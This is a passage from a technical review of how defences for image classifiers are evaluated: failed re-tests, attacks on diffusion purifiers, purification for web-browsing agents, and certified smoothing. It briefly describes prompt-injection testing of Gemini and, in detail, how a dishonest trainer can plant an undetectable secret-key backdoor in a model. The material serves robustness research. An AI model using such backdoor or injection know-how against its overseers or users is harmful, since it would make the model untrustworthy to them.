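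A software default caused some of the errors in the 2022 group. A designer can test a defence that is hard to attack directly by making adversarial examples on the underlying network and feeding them to the defended one. Several designers used AutoAttack for this, but by default it returns the original image when it fails to fool a network. The underlying networks were already robust, so most of the "attacked" images were clean. In a repeat of this test on 1,000 images, SODEF appeared to have 60.9% robust accuracy. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred images that the attack had changed, including those that had not fooled the underlying network, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

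A reader can look for this last mistake in a results table. One defence had a reported accuracy of 67.79% under AutoAttack and 63.83% under a single, older attack. AutoAttack combines four strong attacks, so it should rarely leave accuracy higher than one attack does. The higher figure was a reason to check what AutoAttack had returned.

### What survived

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not show that Mądry and colleagues had overstated their claims for adversarial training. They measured about 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 0.031. AutoAttack later lowered the figure for Mądry and colleagues' network to 44.04%, a small drop compared with the large ones in the table.

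The other defence whose claim held up was cascade adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples made on one network to the training data of a second. Its designers had run a strong attack themselves and reported the poor result, 16% accuracy at a bound of 0.015. The re-test gave 15%. The claim held partly because it was so modest, as ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at that bound.

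Carlini and Wagner regarded only one of the detectors as "not completely broken". It runs the classifier many times with randomly chosen units switched off and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. Their first tailored attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. After they rewrote the attack's loss function, it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the new attack needed changes about five times larger than those needed to fool an undefended network, but people still could not see them.

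Part of a failed defence can also be worth keeping. ME-Net deletes pixels from images and reconstructs them, both in training and at test time. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the version without adversarial training to 15%. They then removed the test-time processing and attacked the classifier alone, but could not get its accuracy below 10%. Attacks usually reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained classifier to zero. Training on processed images had therefore helped a little, while the processing at test time had mostly made the network harder to attack.

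In a 2026 paper on attacks against vision-language models, Zhang and colleagues still counted adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive tests. They added that it scales poorly to large models and that its protection does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

### How the choice of defences shapes the record

Adding up the four studies gives 39 failures among 41 defences, or 95%. This figure is not an estimate of how often defences fail, because the studies differed in how defences were selected and what counted as a failure.

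The 2018 study comes closest to a census because it covered every paper at one conference that met a stated rule. It left out two defences with certificates and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven failures out of nine is therefore the exact rate for eligible papers at that conference in that year, but the rate could be higher or lower in other years and among papers that no leading conference accepted. One of the nine papers was intended as a way to characterise adversarial examples, not as a defence.

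Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate distinct ideas, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. Their collection therefore helps readers learn how defences fail, but it can't be used to estimate how many do. They report every defence they initially selected, so the results did not affect which ones they included.

In a broader sample of 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack, only 13 fell more than ten points below their published figures. Tailored attacks would probably have raised that number. Still, the difference between 13 out of 49 and 39 out of 41 shows how much the failure rate depends on which models researchers choose and what they count as a failure.

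Published retests may also overrepresent broken defences, because a team that breaks a defence has more to write about than a team that tries and fails. Nobody knows how many of these failed attempts there have been.

Re-tests can also be unfair to a defence or wrong, as the first attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere was. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them. Croce and colleagues rebuilt one defence whose paper left out some settings, and their version kept only 34.5% accuracy under the kind of test its designers had used, compared with about 50% in the paper. Their adaptive attack then reduced accuracy to 5.6%, a drop too large to be due to the imperfect copy. The 2020 results are more reliable because Tramèr and colleagues had code for every defence and offered their adversarial examples to the designers, who confirmed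 the findings for twelve of the thirteen papers.

The main lesson from these re-tests is that a designer's own adaptive test doesn't guarantee that a defence works. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, almost none of the re-tested defences had such a test in 2017, a third did in 2018, and "nearly all" did in 2020. "Nearly all" is an overstatement, because their own descriptions identify four of the thirteen 2020 papers as having none. Most of those papers did include an adaptive test, but their claims failed too, so a reader has to look at how good the test was.

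The designers' own adaptive attacks may still have been useful. Four of the thirteen defences had not been tested with one, and the re-test reduced three of these to 5% accuracy or less and found no gain from the fourth. Only three of the thirteen kept more than 5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 (Mixup Inference, ME-Net and a set of adversarially trained detectors), and the designers of all three had tried adaptive attacks. With so few cases, this could be chance, and two of the three owed much of their robustness to adversarial training.

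### Claims that were too strong to be plausible

Some of the claims should have raised doubts before anyone attacked the defences. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an l-infinity bound of 0.5, which is half the full range of a pixel. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give the grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. Another paper, from 2018, claimed over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when the attacker could change 55 pixels. Research published in 2019, a year before the re-test, found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people change their answer.

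Detection claims are harder to judge this way, because a detector can correctly reject the grey image. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) shows how to translate detection claims into claims about classification. A detector counts as robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the original with the correct label and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Tramèr converts any such detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2.

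The classifier receives an image x̂, which an attacker may have moved by up to ε/2 from the original x, and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of x̂ until it finds one, x′, that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for x′.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. And the label is always correct, because

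d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance between two images. The detector is robust at distance ε, so it accepts nothing that close to x with a wrong label. Suppose the detector is robust to changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and an attacker raises a pixel value from 100 to 104. The classifier then searches values from 100 to 108 for that pixel, and none of them is more than 8 away from the original 100.

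Engineers have long known the same fact about codes for sending messages over noisy lines, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier would give a different label to some image within ε/2 of it.

Nobody could run the constructed classifier, because in the example above it would have to search about 10 to the power 2,931 neighbours of a CIFAR-10 image. But the construction is useful for checking claims. One detector's published results implied at least 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l-2 bound of 2.9. If that were true, a classifier built from it would have 75% at a bound of 1.45, where the best classifier of the time had 30%. Tramèr applied the same calculation to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier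 far more robust than any that existed. None of the papers reported such a breakthrough. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated three of the 12.

A detector's designer could object that the constructed classifier is better only because it has unlimited time to search. Tramèr cannot rule this out but considers it unlikely, because adversarially trained networks can classify all their training images correctly under attack and still do badly on new ones. This suggests that they lack data rather than computation, and the construction uses no extra data. Bartoldson and colleagues later showed that more computation during training does improve robustness, but the construction starts from a finished detector and uses its extra computation only when classifying inputs.

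A claim that passes this check may still be false. One of the two detectors that Tramèr's calculation did not flag compares a classifier's scores with and without random noise. Its results implied at least 66% robust accuracy at 8/255, below the 79% that the best classifier achieved at 4/255, so the claim did not look extraordinary. But Tramèr and colleagues had already broken the detector completely in 2020. The check also requires a distance measure that obeys the inequality above, so it can't be applied to attacks that paste a patch onto part of the image.

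Anyone can apply the check by halving the bound in the detection claim and looking up the best classifier at the halved bound on a leaderboard. For example, a paper that reports 90% robust detection on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The leading entry on RobustBench has 73.71%, so the paper needs evidence strong enough to support a 16-point advance in classification.

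### The same question for language models

Defences of language models show a similar but weaker pattern. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences meant to stop Google's Gemini 2.0 from obeying malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. They ran three attacks on each defence, both in a fixed version and in a version adapted to that defence. The adapted version did as well or better in 16 of the 24 cases. The fixed version did better in the other eight, and Shi and colleagues suspect this is because the defended model gave the adaptive search a poor signal to follow, much as gradient masking does in an image classifier. An evaluator therefore needs to run both versions. They also report that testing the later Gemini 2.5 with fixed attacks alone would have led them to overestimate its robustness.

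## Defences that clean the input before classifying it

Purification defences clean each image before classifying it. They are the main family of defences that designers present as making no assumptions about the attack. The best-known example, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) write that purification methods "do not make assumptions on the form of attack and the classification model".

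DiffPure needs no adversarial examples for training and works with an existing classifier, but its main setting, the amount of noise, varied with the attack. The CIFAR-10 tests used one level against l-infinity attacks, a lower one against l-2 attacks, and a higher one for a test that added spatial warping. According to the DiffPure paper, diffusion models are also sensitive to colour, so DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions.

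### Adding noise and removing it again

DiffPure first mixes the image with noise:

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε.

Here xₐ is the image, which may be adversarial, and ε is normally distributed noise. The setting t\* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t\* rises. The diffusion model then runs backwards from t\* to 0, removing noise in many small steps and adding a little fresh noise at each one. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

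At t\* = 0.1, the level for l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, α is about 0.90. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 0.17, more than five times the attacker's bound of 8/255. This noise does not hide the largest attack, which has a Euclidean length of 1.74, because the noise along the attack's direction still has a standard deviation of only 0.17. The noisy adversarial image therefore lies about ten standard deviations from where the noisy original would lie. Whether the attack survives depends on how the diffusion model then denoises the image, and an attacker can try to fool that model too, since it is a neural network.

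Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and adversarial images never move further apart as the noise increases. The theorem does not give the distance between them at the noise level the defence uses. A second theorem limits the distance between the original image and the purified one to the length of the attack plus two terms that grow with t\*. For CIFAR-10 at t\* = 0.1, one of those terms alone is about 13, more than seven times the length of the largest attack, so the bound is too loose to guarantee that the purified image keeps its label.

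More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture, so designers have to choose the noise level t\* by experiment. As Nie and colleagues raised t\*, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. *ADBM* (2024) reports that, for a diffusion purifier at a bound of 8/255, going from 100 to 150 noising steps raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

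With t\* = 0.1, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The best adversarially trained network of the same size, trained without extra data, scored 65.24% under the same attack. In the test with spatial warping, a smaller network whose inputs DiffPure cleaned had 70.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks, 70.9% under l-2 attacks and 55.0% under warping. A network trained against l-infinity attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% on the same three attacks. If these figures were right, DiffPure would have been more robust and more general than adversarial training.

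### How a purifier can defeat the test

*DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles to attacking a diffusion purifier: vanishing or exploding gradients, memory requirements, and randomness. Each can make an attack miss adversarial examples.

An ordinary gradient computation stores the intermediate values of every step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. In May 2026, Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured this on a purifier with 1,500 steps. The ordinary method ran out of memory after 150. Evaluators have used several shortcuts:

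- BPDA, in its simplest form, ignores the purifier's gradient. The attack then favours changes that would fool the bare classifier, and the purifier may remove exactly those.
- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, retraces the purification by solving a second equation and builds up the gradient along the way. It needs little memory. But a computer solves such equations in finite steps, so the retraced path can drift from the real one, and the gradient then belongs to a slightly different computation.
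- A surrogate removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can compute its gradient directly and then try the resulting images on the full defence.

Attacking these defences also takes a long time. With 100 denoising steps, 20 random draws and 100 attack steps, a single image requires 200,000 runs of the diffusion network, plus the gradient computations. Evaluators therefore tend to test a few hundred images and stop the attack early, which leaves measured robust accuracy too high.

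Randomness has a large effect on measured accuracy under attack. When Nie and colleagues used a reverse process that adds no new noise, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although clean accuracy rose slightly. They suggest that this deterministic version is more vulnerable because it is less random. But accuracy would also fall if the randomness had only been disrupting the attack's search, a concern that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also raises.

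### Better gradients, lower accuracy

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) tested DiffPure against several of these attacks on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with a bound of 8/255 and 20 random draws per step. DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA and 74.38% under PGD with adjoint gradients, but only 46.84% under PGD with surrogate gradients. AutoAttack, the standard suite, also used surrogate gradients but left accuracy at 63.60%, so it was much weaker here than PGD with the same gradients.

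GDMP, a related purifier, shows how badly a weak attack can mislead a designer. It steers the cleaned image towards the input to preserve the input's content. The table gives GDMP's accuracy in per cent without this guidance and with guidance based on each of two measures of similarity to the input.

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
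| Pixel differences | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Structural similarity | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, so a designer would choose the one with the highest clean accuracy. That version is the least robust by far, probably because guidance towards the input preserves the attack along with the image.

Lee and Kim also proposed a better purifier, which cleans the image eight times with gradually increasing noise. Its accuracy was 55.82% under their attack, compared with 66.01% under PGD for an adversarially trained network of the same size.

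The surrogate's gradient is still an approximation, which *ADBM* counts as a weakness of the 2023 test. Gradient checkpointing makes the exact gradient practical to compute. The attacker runs the purifier once and saves only the image and the random noise at each step. Then, working backwards from the last step, the attacker recomputes each step, multiplies its gradient into a running product and discards the intermediate values. Because the recomputation reuses the saved noise, the result is the exact gradient of that run. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used this method with averaging over random draws and found that DiffPure and GDMP performed worse than their designers had reported.

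Du and colleagues used it on DiffPure in 2026. All the tests in the next table used CIFAR-10, a bound of 8/255, the same classifier design, 20 draws per attack step and either 510 or 512 images. "Draws per answer" is the number of cleaned copies the defence classifies and combines into its final answer.

| Test of DiffPure | Gradient | Attack | Draws per answer | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
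| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | AutoAttack | 1 | 89.02 | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | PGD, 200 steps | 1 | 90.07 | 46.84 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 88.82 | 43.53 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | PGD, 100 steps | 50 | 93.33 | 41.76 |

Most of the fall came from replacing the adjoint method. The difference between 46.84% and 43.53% is within the sampling error for about 500 images. Du and colleagues also ran the surrogate attack themselves with 50 draws. It left accuracy at 50.59%, about nine points higher than the exact attack did. The two runs are not perfectly matched, because the surrogate run started from lower clean accuracy, but exact gradients seem to strengthen the attack.

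The exact attack also lowers robust accuracy on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 classifier and a bound of 4/255, Nie and colleagues had reported 40.93% and Lee and Kim 38.71%. The exact attack reduced it to 24%, though on only 100 images. DiffPure's l-2 result held up better. On CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.5, robust accuracy fell from a reported 78.58% to 70.00% with one draw and to 77.65% with 50 draws.

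The exact attack is slow, but that does not protect the defence. The attack took 18 minutes per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 23 for the adjoint method on the same hardware. The surrogate took about four minutes.

The largest fall in accuracy was for a defence that Hill himself had helped to design. It cleans images in 1,500 small random steps, guided by a network that scores how natural an image looks. Its accuracy under BPDA had been 54.90%. Each cleaning step follows a gradient, so the exact attack needs second derivatives, but the original network's units make these zero. Du and colleagues therefore retrained the network with smooth units. The new version's accuracy was 49.80% under BPDA and 6.08% under the exact attack. Because the two versions scored similarly under BPDA, the 6.08% probably reflects a real weakness in the design, although it was measured only on the smooth version.

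### What counts as a success against a random defence

Suppose a randomised defence labels an adversarial image correctly on 40% of draws. A test with a single draw counts the image as robust 40% of the time, while a majority vote over 50 draws does so only about 6% of the time. If the defence is right on 60% of draws, the majority vote counts the image as robust about 90% of the time. Voting therefore makes the result more stable, but it can raise or lower accuracy.

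Du and colleagues ran the same attack three times on the same 60 images. With one draw per answer, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 draws, it was 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%. A single run with one draw per answer can easily be off by several points. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu had already used majority votes over several cleaned copies in their 2025 evaluation framework, *DiffBreak*.

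Careless scoring can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Some attack programs record a success as soon as the defence gives one wrong answer, on any draw at any step. Even without an attack, a defence that labels an image correctly on 95% of draws would give at least one wrong answer in 100 draws 99% of the time. The attack in *DiffAttack* had reportedly reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues re-scored the attack's images, accuracy was 55.49% with one draw and 61.57% with 50.

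*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the rule matters. They attacked a faster version of Lee and Kim's purifier on 64 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly, using 100 steps of PGD with a bound of 8/255. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack and fell to 21.9% at its lowest point. Only 14.1% of the images were never misclassified at any step. The average applies if the attacker submits an image once. An attacker who can resubmit images until a random draw produces a misclassification will succeed more often.

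DiffPure makes an ordinary classifier more robust. The classifier usually keeps no accuracy under these attacks by itself, but keeps at most about 42% with DiffPure. Purification seems to add nothing to a network that is already robust, however. Nie and colleagues had reported that the combination improved robust accuracy, but Lee and Kim, using surrogate gradients, found that it reduced robust accuracy. One adversarially trained network kept 69.03% accuracy by itself, 58.24% behind a diffusion purifier with 100 noising steps, and 52.97% with 200 steps.

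### Compression that invents detail

The best evidence that cleaning can work without a diffusion model comes from image compression. A compressor discards details that people barely notice, and these may include the changes made by an attack. Some learned compressors are also designed for realism, meaning their output should be statistically indistinguishable from natural photographs. If such a compressor discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves, it fills in a plausible new one.

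Räber and colleagues suspected that this realism made some compressors robust. They placed several compressors in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Two of them, MRIC and CRDR, have an adjustable realism setting, so the team could vary realism within a single network. All the compressors are deterministic, which avoids the problem of random answers.

The table shows accuracy in per cent with a ResNet-50 classifier and a bound of 4/255. Hyperprior is a simpler compressor that is not designed for realism. Most of these attacks used ten or twenty steps.

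| Attack | Hyperprior | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.73 | 46.02 | 61.72 |
| PGD on the classifier alone | 48.76 | 44.92 | 59.80 |
| PGD through the compressor | 78.84 | 16.30 | 35.88 |
| BPDA, compressor treated as having no effect | 10.94 | 39.36 | 56.36 |
| BPDA, with a network trained to imitate the compressor | 0.98 | 28.96 | 47.62 |
| Making the compressor distort the image | 78.82 | 41.28 | 55.67 |
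| PGD through a different realism setting | not applicable | 16.30 | 34.50 |

Hyperprior is a clear case of gradient masking. PGD with full access had no effect on it, while an attack that ignored the compressor lowered its accuracy by 30 points. Replacing the compressor's gradient with random numbers made almost no difference to PGD, so that gradient carried no useful information. With a better substitute for the gradient, accuracy fell to 1%.

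For CRDR, by contrast, the attack that used its own gradient was nearly the strongest, as expected when gradients are informative. The high-realism version kept more than twice as much accuracy as the low-realism version. MRIC also kept more accuracy at high realism (39.00%) than at low realism (26.68%), but the team tried fewer attacks on it.

Ten steps of PGD are too few, however. When the team ran 400 steps on a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy for CRDR with high realism fell from 36.10% to 19.22% at a bound of 4/255, and from 24.36% to 6.46% at 8/255. With low realism, accuracy at 4/255 fell from 16.24% to 7.68%. High realism was still more robust than low realism under the longer attack, but much of the apparent robustness at ten steps was lost.

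The paper calls CRDR's robustness (35.88%) comparable to that of an adversarially trained network (33.20%) and DiffPure (38.71%). But CRDR's figure comes from ten steps, while the other two come from Lee and Kim, who used 20. After 50 steps, CRDR's figure falls to 23.30%. CRDR also lowers clean accuracy a lot, since the classifier reaches about 80% without it.

Realism alone is not enough either. HiFiC, a realistic counterpart to Hyperprior, kept 11.83% accuracy at 4/255, while ELIC, a newer compressor that does not emphasise realism, kept 16.43%. The comparisons within CRDR and within MRIC are more convincing because fewer other factors differ between the two settings.

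Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the benefit of realism. They plotted the loss near an image and found that it varied about six times as much with CRDR as without it, at both realism settings. This suggests that CRDR causes some masking and that realism does not add to it. Because of that masking, a better attack may exist, as one did for a defence they had proposed earlier, which compresses an image repeatedly. With 50 rounds of JPEG compression, that defence kept 67.92% accuracy under an attack that computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but only 7.10% under an attack that used the gradient of just one round.

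The team did not test compressors based on diffusion models, the most realistic kind, because of the cost. They also did not repeat their experiments with different random starting points. They ran the 400-step test only with ordinary PGD, so nobody knows how much CRDR's accuracy would fall under longer versions of the other attacks. When they placed CRDR in front of 11 leading ImageNet models from RobustBench, every model's accuracy fell at every bound, much as it had with diffusion purifiers.

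### Purifiers for agents that read web pages

Purification is attractive for software agents that act on what they see, because an operator can add a purifier without retraining the model. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) tested purification on an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images and text. The agent had to find a named product on a shop page with five product photographs. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product so that the agent would choose it. The bound on the alteration was 64/255, large enough for people to see the change but still recognise the products.

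Diffusion purifiers usually shrink the input to the size their model expects, here 256 by 256 pixels. Even without an attack, this lowered the agent's accuracy on photographs containing text by 35.7 points. Cleaning overlapping tiles at the original size lowered it by 4.0 points.

The main purifier in the study, Divide-and-Conquer (DC), adds more noise to the parts of the image that the model attends to than elsewhere. Lin and colleagues tested a fast version, with four denoising steps, against an attacker who knew the agent's model and task but not the defence, and against one who knew the defence and computed exact gradients through it. The last two columns show accuracy in per cent on 60 attacked pages, with margins of error of about 7 to 13 points.

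| Defence | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Attacker does not know the defence | Attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC with more noise in the unattended parts | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Diffusion purifier with one fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| JPEG compression | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise only | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |

DC scored 30 points lower when the attacker knew about the defence. DC and its noisier variant looked equally good in the first set of results, but they differed by 23 points against the better-informed attacker. The diffusion purifiers still did much better than JPEG or plain noise, so they do more than hide the model from an uninformed attacker.

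Another purifier in the study, SSNI, estimates from each image how much noise to add. This brings back an assumption about the form of the attack, namely that it will raise the estimate. Smooth, low-frequency changes to the product photographs raised the estimate by only about 1%. Against attackers who did not know the defence, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%.

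The accuracies against the informed attacker are upper bounds, and some are probably loose. When Lin and colleagues extended the attack from 60 steps to 180 on 20 pages and added a restart, accuracy fell by another 15 points for the fixed noise level and 2.5 points for DC. They also raised the perturbation bound on ten pages. From 8/255 to 24/255, the fixed level's accuracy fell from 80% to 75%, but DC's rose from 70% to 75%, although a larger bound should make the attack more successful. At 128/255, accuracy fell to 35% for the fixed level and 30% for DC. The gradients therefore help the attack when the bound is large, but ten pages are too few to tell whether it is missing smaller changes that would also work.

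## Guarantees that hold for every attack within a stated bound

More testing can tighten the upper bounds that attacks give, but it cannot always expose a classifier that isn't robust. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can build a classifier that has an adversarial example for every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one. Anyone with the trainer's secret key can quickly compute a small change to an input that makes the classifier err.

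### A classifier that passes every test

The simplest of these constructions uses digital signatures. Anyone can check a signature with a public key, but producing a valid signature for a message is infeasible without the secret key. The trainer takes a finished classifier and adds a component that reads each input as a message followed by a signature. Ordinary inputs contain no valid signature, so the original classifier answers. An attacker with the secret key can write a valid signature into an inconspicuous part of the input, such as the last digits of some values, and the component then returns whatever label the attacker wants. Without the key, a gradient attack, a random search and an adaptive attack would all have to forge a signature, and seeing other people's doctored inputs doesn't make that easier.

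This construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to invert) exist. An evaluator who reads the code might still notice the signature check, even without being able to trigger it.

A second construction hides the backdoor from that evaluator too. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose units take the cosine of randomly weighted sums of the input. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Adding the secret key to any input then flips the sign of every hidden unit, which flips the answer. Detecting the tampering is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis of some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For a network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with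 zero, Goldwasser and colleagues rely instead on the difficulty of finding a hidden, fully connected group in a large random graph. Nobody has proved that this problem or the lattice problems are as hard as assumed.

These results concern malicious trainers, so they don't show that honest defences hide such backdoors. The second construction doesn't cover deep networks trained end to end, but it does limit what a certificate can achieve. If an efficient program could certify every robust network of this kind, it would accept a robust honest network and reject the tampered one, and so distinguish two networks that are supposed to be indistinguishable. Certification therefore has to rely on the classifier's design. Designers can train a network so that a particular proof works on it, or wrap any network in a procedure that has its own guarantee.

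### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing is such a wrapper. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. For a given image, g returns the label that f gives most often when every pixel value receives independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Nobody can compute that label exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it from samples:

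1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies of the image and notes the most common label, for example "cat".
2. It runs f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many f labels "cat".
3. From this count, it computes a lower bound p_A on the true probability of "cat", with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p_A is above one half, it returns "cat" and a radius. Otherwise it abstains.

The radius is

R = (σ / 2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ].

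Here p_B is an upper bound on the probability of any other label, which the program sets to 1 − p_A. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change to the input with a Euclidean length below R.

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 and f labels 90,300 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The lower bound p_A is then about 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Φ⁻¹ is 1.28 at 0.9 and −1.28 at 0.1, so R is (0.25/2) × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32.

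That is a small radius by the usual l-infinity standard. A change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 1.74, so this certificate covers changes of only about 1.5/255 to each value. With this noise and 100,000 copies, the radius can't exceed about 0.95 even if f labels every copy "cat".

No attack algorithm appears in the proof. It takes an arbitrary change δ and looks for the base classifier that would cope with it worst. The noisy copies of the original image form a cloud of points, and the noisy copies of the altered image form an identical cloud shifted by δ. The proof uses only one fact about f, which is that it labels at least a share p_A of the first cloud "cat". Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst such classifier has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. It labels the following share of the second cloud "cat":

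Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖ / σ ).

In the example, a change of length 0.2 can lower the share of "cat" from 90% to 68% at worst. The share can fall to 50%, where the majority can change, only if the length is at least 0.32. These limits hold for every δ of a given length, however the attacker finds it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

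The proof assumes nothing about f, so it holds even if f has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed smoothing as a remedy for their own backdoors and found that it neutralises changes much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Smoothing is slow. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the program abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker who cannot change the smoothed classifier's answer may still be able to make the program abstain by bringing two labels close to a tie.

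Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate covering at least the stated bound. More noise allows larger certified radii but obscures more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' best model for a radius of 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy. Their best model for a radius of 3 had 44% clean accuracy and 12% certified accuracy.

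### Smoothing with a pretrained diffusion model

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on them. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoided this training by combining a pretrained diffusion model with a pretrained classifier. DiffPure has the same two components, but the 2022 method classifies many denoised copies of each image and takes the most common label, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the result.

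The noise has to match what the diffusion model expects. As in DiffPure's formula, that is a picture scaled by √α plus noise of standard deviation √(1 − α), whereas smoothing adds noise of standard deviation σ to an unscaled picture. Carlini and colleagues therefore pick the denoising step at which

(1 − α) / α = σ²,

multiply the noisy image by √α, and run the model once. For example, noise of 0.25 on a scale of 0 to 1 is 0.5 on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1, which gives α = 0.8. One run is much cheaper than the usual hundreds, and it also gave more accurate classifications. The team suspects that each further step destroys some information about the original picture by adding new noise.

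On ImageNet, this method had 82.8% clean accuracy and 71.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, 14 points above the previous best. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, it had 88.1% clean and 63.0% certified accuracy without retraining. Fine-tuning the classifier raised these to 91.2% and 65.5%. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 13.1%, while several methods with specially trained classifiers reached 20% or more. The CIFAR-10 system processed 825 images per second on an A100 graphics card, so a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes about two minutes.

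Using an unadapted classifier lowers accuracy. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured how far denoised CIFAR-10 images were from the originals and found that the distance grew with the noise level. They then searched for the noise that made the denoised images hardest to classify correctly, and trained the classifier on those images. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The search resembles PGD, but the certificate doesn't depend on how well the search works.

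Choosing the noise level separately for each image could also improve results, because the best level differs between images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to make this choice. The proof still works if the chosen level stays the same throughout the certified region, so the final radius is the smaller of the two models' radii. The two models' chances of error add up. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 15.6% higher in relative terms than with earlier methods that adjust the noise. Predictions took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

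### Following intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives certificates for l-infinity changes. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values the attacker can choose, then computes an interval for every unit in the network, layer by layer.

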